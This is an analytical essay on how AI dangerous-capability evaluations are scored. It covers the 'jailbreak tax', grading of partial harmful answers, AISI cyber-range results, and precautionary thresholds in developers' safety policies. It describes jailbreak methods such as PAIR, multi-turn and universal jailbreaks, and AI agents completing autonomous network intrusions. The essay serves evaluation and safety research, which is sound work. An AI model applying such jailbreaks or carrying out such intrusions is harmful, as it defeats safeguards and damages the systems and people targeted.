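The loss was smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from its own safety training. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy was 26%. To check that the strange wording didn't cause the drop, Nikolić and colleagues used a matching set of problems about unicorns and magic potions as the baseline. A developer has little reason to trust a safeguard that attackers get past almost every time if the answers keep about three-quarters of their accuracy.

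Souly and colleagues had already found signs of the same effect. They applied 37 attacks to a model without safety training, so any change in its answers had to come from the attack rather than from a tendency to refuse. They also tested the attacks on GPT-4o with harmless general-knowledge questions. In both tests, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between the two among their eight attacks, and they note that the one jailbreak tested on AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, caused little loss in performance. Some attacks do make answers worse, then, but an evaluator can't infer this from how often an attack overcomes refusals.

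Results for PAIR cast some doubt on StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues identify PAIR as one of the few attacks that work. Yet Nikolić and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on school maths more than any other attack they tested, even though they told the attacking model not to alter the question. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a single error can make a maths answer wrong, while a hateful leaflet can contain several and still be usable. Another possible explanation is that StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that merely read well.

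Huang and colleagues fairly object that biology and maths questions may not represent real malicious requests, which limits what the results show. A multiple-choice test also understates the damage, because a model that guessed at random would still get a quarter of the answers right. Nikolić and colleagues want developers to give researchers access to models without safety training, so that researchers could measure the tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

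### Convincing but wrong

One of the jailbroken models in *The Jailbreak Tax* worked through a problem about smugglers' pay in detail, but it split the shipments between pay rates for no reason and arrived at a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge rating that answer for specificity and convincingness might well have given it high marks, because it is often harder to tell whether an answer is right than whether it is specific.

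In their defence, Souly and colleagues chose questions whose answers an ordinary person can look up, which gives a judge a reasonable chance of spotting nonsense, and their scores closely followed human ratings. But the human raters were hired labellers, so the agreement shows that they and the judge rated the same answers as convincing. It doesn't show that the judge would be accurate on a question about a pathogen, where both might be fooled.

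Chu and colleagues respond by adding a fact-checker. It breaks the response into single claims, checks each one on the web, using Wikipedia as the trusted source, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The judge receives the labels and lowers its marks for errors. They tested this on 200 responses to questions whose answers they had taken from Wikipedia. Of these responses, 144 contained no correct information. The fact-checker raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 85% to 97%, largely because the judge stopped passing answers with subtle mistakes.

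Those questions suited the method. A fact-checker that relies on an encyclopaedia can confirm only what is already public, so it will label a correct but little-known detail "unknown", even though that detail could be the most valuable part of the response.

### Useful to whom

The rules above grade a response against the request and don't account for what the attacker already knows. Under JADES, if a request has five equally weighted parts, an answer that supplies one part perfectly and omits the others scores 0.2, which counts as a failed attack. That verdict is probably right if the attacker is a novice, but an expert who already had the other four parts would now have the whole plan.

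This objection applies more strongly to JailMeter, because it discards every incomplete answer. For attacks spread over several turns, Huang and colleagues also labelled only the model's final response, because the designers of those attacks generally judge them that way. But an attacker keeps the whole conversation and may have collected what they needed before the last turn. The same is true of the fragment-gathering attacker described by Glukhov and colleagues.

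A disagreement in the JADES review shows how much the right weighting depends on the attacker one imagines. For a request about making and distributing counterfeit money, the model gave half the weight to avoiding detection. The reviewers thought this was too much because the request was mainly about making and passing the notes. They were right about the wording, but a counterfeiter who already has good notes might want only the advice on not getting caught.

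Supporters of the view can reply that the partial category in JADES records incomplete answers, so an evaluator who worries about skilled attackers can count them as breaches. The two-level scale already counts anything above 0.25 as a breach. An evaluator could also give most weight to the steps a skilled attacker would find hardest, so that a fragment supplying one of them would score highly. That would answer much of the objection, but it requires expert graders, which phrase matching does not.

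Grading by usability can also overstate how much an answer helps an attacker, because a complete and correct answer gets full marks even if the attacker could have found it with a web search. StrongREJECT's requests are designed to have answers that can be found this way. A high score on StrongREJECT shows that the safeguard let specific information through, which is a reason to fix the safeguard, but it is poor evidence of uplift.

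### Weak models and strong safeguards

A usefulness score depends on both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well, so a low score may come from a lack of either. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. The developer of such a model might conclude that its safeguards worked, reuse them on a more capable model, and only then discover that they were ineffective.

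Souly and colleagues deliberately combine willingness and ability in one score, because an attacker gets nothing from a willing model that doesn't know the answer. This is sensible for estimating how much harm the model could do today, but less helpful for testing a safeguard that the developer means to reuse. A developer can distinguish the two by reporting the refusal decision separately, which StrongREJECT already records as *r*, and by testing a helpful-only model to see what the safeguard was blocking.

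The stricter definition of success does not make the models look safe either. Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 attacks scored low when used alone, and the strongest averaged 0.74 against GPT-4o. But when they took the best result across the attacks for each request, as a persistent attacker would, the average rose to 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.99 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 for Llama 3.1 70B.

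## Partial progress or a complete result in capability tests

Agents often complete only part of a task in tests of dangerous capability because the tasks are long. An agent may break into several machines on a simulated network but never reach the data it was told to steal.

Some evaluators give credit for each stage that the agent finishes. They argue that the completion rate on a hard task can stay at zero for one model after another and then jump, which leaves developers and governments no time to prepare. Others count only complete results, because an agent that breaks into a system but doesn't reach the data hasn't stolen anything.

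Suppose a helpful-only model gave the partial answer in the five-part example, with three parts correct. If each part earns equal credit, the model scores 0.6 under the first view and 0 under the second. A later model that got four parts right would also score 0 under the second view, so a developer who tracked only complete answers would see no change until a model got all five.

### Subtasks, milestones and expert help

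*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The best agents of 2024, working without guidance, finished only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours, so a count of finished tasks showed nothing about progress on most of the set. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke the tasks into subtasks, each a question with a checkable answer, and also reported the share that an agent got right. However, each question helps the agent by indicating what to look for next, so an agent that does well with the questions might not be able to complete the task without them.

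Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) used milestones to test whether an agent could spread on its own, for instance by installing a language model on a new server. It also measured how much expert help the agent needed, by having the agent propose several actions at a step and an expert pick the best. Choosing one of *N* options supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so picking the best of eight at each of ten steps supplies at most 30 bits. An agent that needs only a few bits is close to completing the task without help.

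The bits can't be converted directly into a chance of success without help, because more than one of the eight options may have worked at each step. If only one would have worked each time, thirty bits would mean a chance of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. If four would have worked, the agent's chance is one half per step and about one in a thousand over all ten steps.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later criticised existing tests as ad hoc. They examined the whole attack chain, partly to find what those tests leave out.

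Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, reports results for both single tasks and whole operations. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 single-task challenges at least once and averaged a 59% success rate on whole scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-task and scenario figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts any success and the other is an average, but Irregular would expect a gap between them. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but these failures suggest that they overestimate it, because a model that can do every task but can't combine them will look more dangerous than it is.

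The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, asks for a pass-or-fail result as the main score, with more detailed scores alongside it. For long tasks, it advises testing each significant step separately and adding one test of the whole task. It also discourages having a language model rate outputs numerically, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. Partial credit therefore has to come from events that a program can check.

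### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known test of this kind is The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, or simulated network built for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, with deliberate weaknesses and a planted attack route. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

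AISI divides the route into 32 steps, grouped under nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A program checks the agent's progress, and the score for a run is the share of the 32 steps completed. Every step counts equally. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no signal of partial progress, so the step count doesn't guide it the way Cybench's questions do. In most of the tests below, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes).

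In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

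| Model | Reported | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

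The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the early version was internal and that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the stronger one. The April result therefore came from a weaker model than the one those participants had.

The averages also don't show how the runs ended. In April, Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs that reached the end.

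Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, yet it finished once. That single finish is weak evidence of a real difference, since a model with a 10% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

The same assessment reports results from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that gives credit for each stage of turning a known flaw in a browser engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last and most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on 20 of them on average. An official who saw only the 32% might well have assumed that Kimi K3 could produce some complete attacks.

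### What a decision-maker would have known

An official deciding in March 2026 whether companies should prepare for AI systems that can take over a small network unaided could consult AISI's results. The completion rate was zero for every model tested, including Opus 4.6, released the month before, so that rate would give the official no reason to treat the matter as urgent.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which averages 11 steps. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached 16 steps. A gain of about five steps in three months is a good reason to start preparing.

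They would have been a poor guide to the date, though. A straight line through those two points reaches step 32 near the end of 2026, but the first complete attacks came in April. The average reaches 32 only when every run succeeds, while a first complete attack takes just one successful run. AISI's charts also show the range from the worst run to the best, and the best run is a better guide to when the first complete attack might come.

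Step counts can also exaggerate how close a model is to the leaders. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. An evaluator who gave credit only for the early milestones would have rated the two models as equal.

A complete attack supports a much more definite claim than partial progress does. After April, AISI could state that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had gained access. An average of 22 steps without a completion would not have justified that claim.

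Even evaluators who give no partial credit have reason to record where a run stopped. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. An official who knew only that it had failed might have concluded that industrial systems were beyond the model. A month later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

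The point where a run stopped doesn't establish why it stopped. AISI cautions that a model can stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long operation. A developer would expect different things from the next model depending on the cause.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

A simple calculation shows why average progress can rise steadily while completions stay rare. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has the same chance *p* of completing each one. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, and that the run ends at the first failure. The agent completes step *k* only if it has succeeded *k* times in a row, which has probability *p* to the power *k*. Hence

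$$P(\text{complete}) = p^{32}, \qquad \text{average steps} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

| Chance of success per step | Average steps | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |

From the first row to the last, average progress rises less than threefold, while the completion rate rises fifteenfold. Over a chain this long, improving single-step success from 90% to 98% takes a model from rarely completing the attack to completing it about half the time, though the same improvement might look modest in a test of separate tasks. A model that passes 98% of single-step tests still fails nearly half of the complete attacks.

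AISI's results don't fit this formula very well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of about 22%, but it completed none of its runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, which implies 46%, but it completed 30%. Kimi K3 completed 10%, compared with a predicted 25%. With ten runs per model, chance could explain any one of these gaps. But all three models finished less often than the formula predicts, as one would expect if the harder steps came late in the chain.

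Unless the steps are assumed to be equal, the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how many runs finish the task. If every run of a 32-step task stops after step 16, the average is 16 and no run is complete. If half the runs fail at the first step and the other half complete all 32, the average is also 16, but the completion rate is 50%.

It is also doubtful that the steps are independent. An agent that makes a good plan or a lucky discovery early on may do better at every later step. Suppose half the runs have a 0.92 chance of success at each step and the other half have a 0.98 chance. The average chance is still 0.95, but the completion rate is 30% instead of 19%, because the higher chance raises completion more than the lower chance reduces it. The failures that Irregular describes have the opposite effect, since an agent that can't repair its own errors carries them into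 later steps.

Several steps may also depend on the same skill. If ten of the 32 steps need a skill that the older model lacks, its runs will stop at the first of those ten. A new model that has acquired the skill can get past all ten, and a forecaster who treated the steps as independent would not have predicted the jump.

Finally, a real agent that fails a step tries again until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of tokens, so its chance of success at each step depends partly on its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on this range were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview at a high score that was still short of complete.

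### Bottlenecks and missing steps

Equal credit for each step is hard to defend, because the number of steps depends on how the evaluator divides the work. If the evaluator splits an easy first stage into ten steps instead of two, every model appears to make more progress. Evaluators can instead weight each step by the time it takes a human expert. AISI uses expert times to rank its shorter tasks, but it also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

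One hard step in an attack can matter more than all the others. If 31 steps are routine for a trained attacker and one requires a rare skill, a model that does only the routine steps scores 97% under step credit, while a model that does only the hard one scores 3%. The trained attacker would prefer the second model, so step credit ranks them in the wrong order. Scoring only complete attacks gives both models zero, so it doesn't distinguish them.

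To rank partial results properly, an evaluator has to specify who is using the model, just as when grading partial answers to harmful requests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point where harm becomes feasible to a gate. Every attacker, such as a state or a criminal group, already has some of the expertise, money, equipment and access it needs, and a model adds some of what is missing. The evaluator should measure what that attacker still needs before harm becomes feasible.

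An incomplete attack chain can still contribute to harm. If a model stalls partway through an attack and a person helps it continue, they may finish an attack that neither could manage alone. A second model might also be able to take over. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model built on a different model's progress, which saved time and money. A half-finished intrusion on a real network can also leave a way in for later attackers.

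The claim is stronger where what is missing is physical. CSIS points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. A novice with every written step but neither of these is still far from a weapon, so a score of 90% on the written steps would be a false alarm about the novice, though it might be a fair warning about a state that already has the centrifuges.

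Supporters of completion-only scoring can reasonably reply that evaluators should keep the strict criterion but apply it to a person and a model working together. This test measures uplift, crediting a partial contribution only when it leads to a complete attack. But it costs far more than running an agent ten times, and it gives no warning if nobody finishes. Step counts would still be useful as a secondary measure, and a developer could tie a warning level to them.

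### A range without a list of steps

By late 2026, The Last Ones had become so easy that it no longer separated the leading models, and AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no planted route, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. An evaluator could still mark waypoints, such as gaining control of one of the network's three main sections, but a capable agent might bypass them.

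AISI published the first results in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal, administrative control of the research section, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs not cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range had taken five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that it "was solved the first time we used it". An official who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had no warning that newer models could solve the range.

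These complete results still need qualifying. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that nobody was defending the network, and adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they finished the attack without having to get past the outer machines first. AISI plans to test the next version of the range from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

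## The view that danger is presumed until ruled out

When a model fails a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, it may be too weak to do harm, or the evaluators may have missed what it can do. Some evaluators would presume that the model is dangerous until its developer rules this out. If serious doubt remains, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the release. Under the opposite rule, the developer can carry on as before until someone shows that the model is dangerous.

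### Ruling in and ruling out

To *rule in* or *rule out* a capability is to establish with high confidence that a model does or does not have it at a worrying level. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would rule a capability in and which would rule it out.

Many tests can either rule out a dangerous capability or show that a model has it, but not both. In an invented example from the standard, a model takes a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory work, on which science undergraduates average 60%. The test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model can't give expert help there. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, so the model would need further testing.

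The difference follows from Barnett and Thiergart's conditions for a proxy. An easy test often measures something necessary but far from sufficient for the target. Such tests are useful while models fail them, but once models pass, evaluators learn little more and need harder, slower tests.

In the five-part example, none of the ten attempts produced a complete answer. That doesn't rule much out, because a model that answered completely in 26% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of never doing so in ten. An evaluator who presumes danger would therefore record that the developer hasn't yet shown that the safeguard holds. If a helpful-only model had given the partial answer, this evaluator would ask the developer to show that the other two parts were beyond the model, for instance by testing it with better tools and more attempts.

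### The costs of being wrong

The usual argument for this presumption is that false reassurance can cost far more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss if a dangerous model goes out unprotected, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *e* the share of the loss that they would prevent. The safeguards are worth their cost if

$$p\,e\,L > C, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{C}{e\,L}$$

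Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. A developer who adds them only when danger is more likely than not is using a threshold 250 times as high.

Nobody can fill in this formula with much confidence. Anthropic states in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can't base an estimate of the risk of AI-assisted weapons on solid real-world statistics. The calculation therefore supports leaning towards caution but doesn't settle how far. The burden of caution also depends on what the developer does. A filter that blocks a narrow class of questions may impose little burden, while withholding a model from medical researchers could impose a very large one, partly on patients.

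Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a test sets no upper bound on what it can do, so a developer can never rule out a capability with certainty. Under a rule that required certainty, every model would count as dangerous, however weak. Evaluators who presume danger therefore have to say how much evidence is enough to rule it out, and most of the practical disagreement is about that amount.

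### The safety buffer

A *safety buffer* is a gap between the capability level at which a developer stops accepting results as reassuring and the higher level that it fears. The gap allows for measurement error, for improvement between rounds of testing, and for users who find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required the company to design its tests with a buffer, so that they gave warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale short of the threshold. In the published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it didn't explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between evaluations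 from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That gives models more time to improve between tests, which is a reason for a wider buffer.

Later wording used no number. A since-replaced version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording is more honest than a figure that nobody can measure, but an outsider cannot check whether a given distance was sufficient.

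### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 applied unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below that capability threshold.

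Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but it began preparing them for later models, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It couldn't reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. When it released the model in May 2025, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. It applied the protections anyway and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. It also wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

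The protections included classifiers that screen conversations for a narrow class of weapons-related content, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model. Before the release, Anthropic had held a public challenge to find a *universal jailbreak* (one method that works across a whole subject) against an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four answered all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. The pass mark was cautious. On every question it was lower than the average score of a helpful-only model, so an attacker could succeed with an incomplete answer.

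Anthropic applied the presumption of danger to only part of the decision. The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic considered whether this meant blocking every path to harm, or blocking the most likely paths with complete reliability, and rejected both readings as disproportionate. It required only significant obstacles on the most likely paths, and accepted a lower level of protection against people who would need just a little guidance. So it would not release the model with ordinary protections while the model's capability was uncertain, but it was willing to release the model with some uncertainty about the new protections. Anthropic had a reasonable defence, since a standard that no safeguard could meet would amount to a ban. But a presumption of danger can lose much of its force if the developer relaxes it when judging the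 safeguards.

OpenAI has made several decisions of the same kind:

| Date | Model | Level | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Designated Critical |

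OpenAI went from a suspicion to a designation in under a month with GPT-6 Astra. A company that waited for the designation before preparing would have lost that time. But this is only one case, and the biological ratings remain unresolved. In September 2026, sixteen months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed a very similar threshold. Nobody has found out whether the 2025 ratings were false alarms, so we can't use them to estimate how often precaution is mistaken.

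### The zone of ambiguity

When it announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

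Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards in these cases as a precaution. But it had also wanted the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and its own uncertainty weakened that case. Even if a company is willing to act on a presumption of danger, its competitors can reasonably ask for evidence before doing the same, especially when the measures are expensive.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of public goals, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A critic could fairly object that Anthropic loosened its policy just as it was losing the ability to rule danger out, which is when a presumption of danger matters most. Anthropic replies that one company might be unable to achieve the old policy's strongest safeguards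 alone, and that keeping the old structure would have required defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet.

In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6. Whether one model is clearly more capable than another is much easier to establish than whether a model can replace a researcher, so tying the duty to the first question avoids much of the argument about the second.

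### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not crossed

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports on both thresholds.

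Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross" CB-1, but it treats the threshold as reached and applies the matching safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, where experts averaged 0.221. The results were less alarming on a test of evading DNA-order screening. The model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic plans to retire that test because the automatic marking may reject workable approaches and accept unworkable designs.

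For CB-2, the same card uses a different default. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not cross the threshold. Its reasons are that the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of how reliable its own technical claims are, and that it makes mistakes only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricts access to some research biology, as it did for Claude Mythos 5, so its safeguards resemble those of a company that presumes danger, even though its verdict does not presume it.

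The evidence was more mixed than the verdict. Experts who planned attack scenarios with the model rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

Anthropic also ran a planning exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each teamed up with an expert in using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.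 Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. That comes close to the substitution CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive and the specialists were not necessarily among the world's best.

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they criticised the basis for the finding. It relied heavily on the subjective opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. There were only three chemists, and one disagreed completely with the others, so replacing a single chemist could change the result. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of RNA sequence design had understated the model's ability, and they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent body to check its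 chemical and biological findings before release, although it had asked the research group METR to do this for the risks from automated AI research.

The card gives a further reason for doubt. Anthropic based its verdict partly on the overconfidence and scaling errors found by people testing for dangerous uses. Those testers generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic notes that these weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version, though it saw some of them in Mythos 5.1 too. An evaluator who presumes danger would want to know how many would remain if the model were prepared more carefully, and whether a competent team could work around them.

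Anthropic also recently revised the wording of CB-2, in version 3.3 of the policy (May 2026), saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the current text, the test is whether a well-resourced team using the model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. This helps evaluators because they can compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist. But the threshold covers the whole path from design to dissemination, and the policy's phrase "functionally substitute" leaves a lot to judgement.

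Revising a threshold is sensible if the old one addressed the wrong danger, but revisions, especially frequent ones, make verdicts on successive models harder to compare. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed. It could remove most of the suspicion about a revision by also judging the next model under the old wording.

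### An alarming score classed as inconclusive

The presumption of danger is harder to apply to another result in the same system card. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version could run a covert influence campaign, and its score fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The test appears *saturated*, meaning models now score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them, and it measures success against simulated targets instead of people.

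Both reasons have some merit. A saturated test can't show how far a model has gone past the level the test was designed to detect. A simulated voter may also be far easier to persuade than a real one. If so, the test works like the troubleshooting exam described above, where a low score rules out the capability and a high score only means that more testing is needed.

But that defence depends on the simulated targets being easier to manipulate than real ones. If they are harder, the score understates the danger. The developer needs to establish which is true, preferably before seeing the score, because otherwise it could accept a low result as reassuring and dismiss a high one as unrealistic. Saturation is a weaker excuse, because it explains why the test can't distinguish between strong models but doesn't make a high score reassuring.

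An evaluator who presumes danger would accept the label "inconclusive" but conclude that the developer should apply the Tier 2 safeguards, because it hasn't ruled the capability out. Those safeguards would stay in place until a study with human participants gives a better answer. Under the opposite presumption, the same label would not change the safeguards. The label therefore determines what the developer should do only if the policy states what follows from it.

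### The missing piece

Some critics argue that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards a verdict of "not crossed" because they describe an end state, a complete weapon or something close to it. An evaluator needs evidence about the whole path to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but a developer can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Nobody can ethically test the last steps, so some evidence will always be missing, and the bias can arise even when developers act in good faith.

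An evaluator who presumes safety until every stage of a dangerous process is proven will often miss dangerous models, even when each test is fairly good. Suppose a model can do all four stages, and the test for each stage has an 80% chance of detecting this, independently of the others. The chance that all four tests detect it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the evaluator concludes "not crossed" whenever any stage remains unproven, that conclusion will be wrong about 59% of the time for a model that has crossed the threshold. Leaving one stage untested raises the error rate to 100%.

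However, this holds only if no one has shown that the step is missing. If the model can't do the step and the attacker can't get help with it elsewhere, one missing step is enough to prevent the harm. A developer who cites a missing step should therefore have to show that both conditions hold. Anthropic's list of weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 is a partial attempt to do that, since it draws on what testers saw and not just on a lack of evidence.

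The bias arises when a policy uses an end-state threshold and also requires proof of danger before protections apply, so the critics also put too much of the blame on the end state. The ASL-3 threshold described an end state too, in which a person with basic training gets significant help with a weapon. Opus 4 still received the protections because the policy applied them to any model not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Requiring proof of safety rather than proof of danger would remove the bias without changing the threshold, though the developer would have to accept more false alarms.

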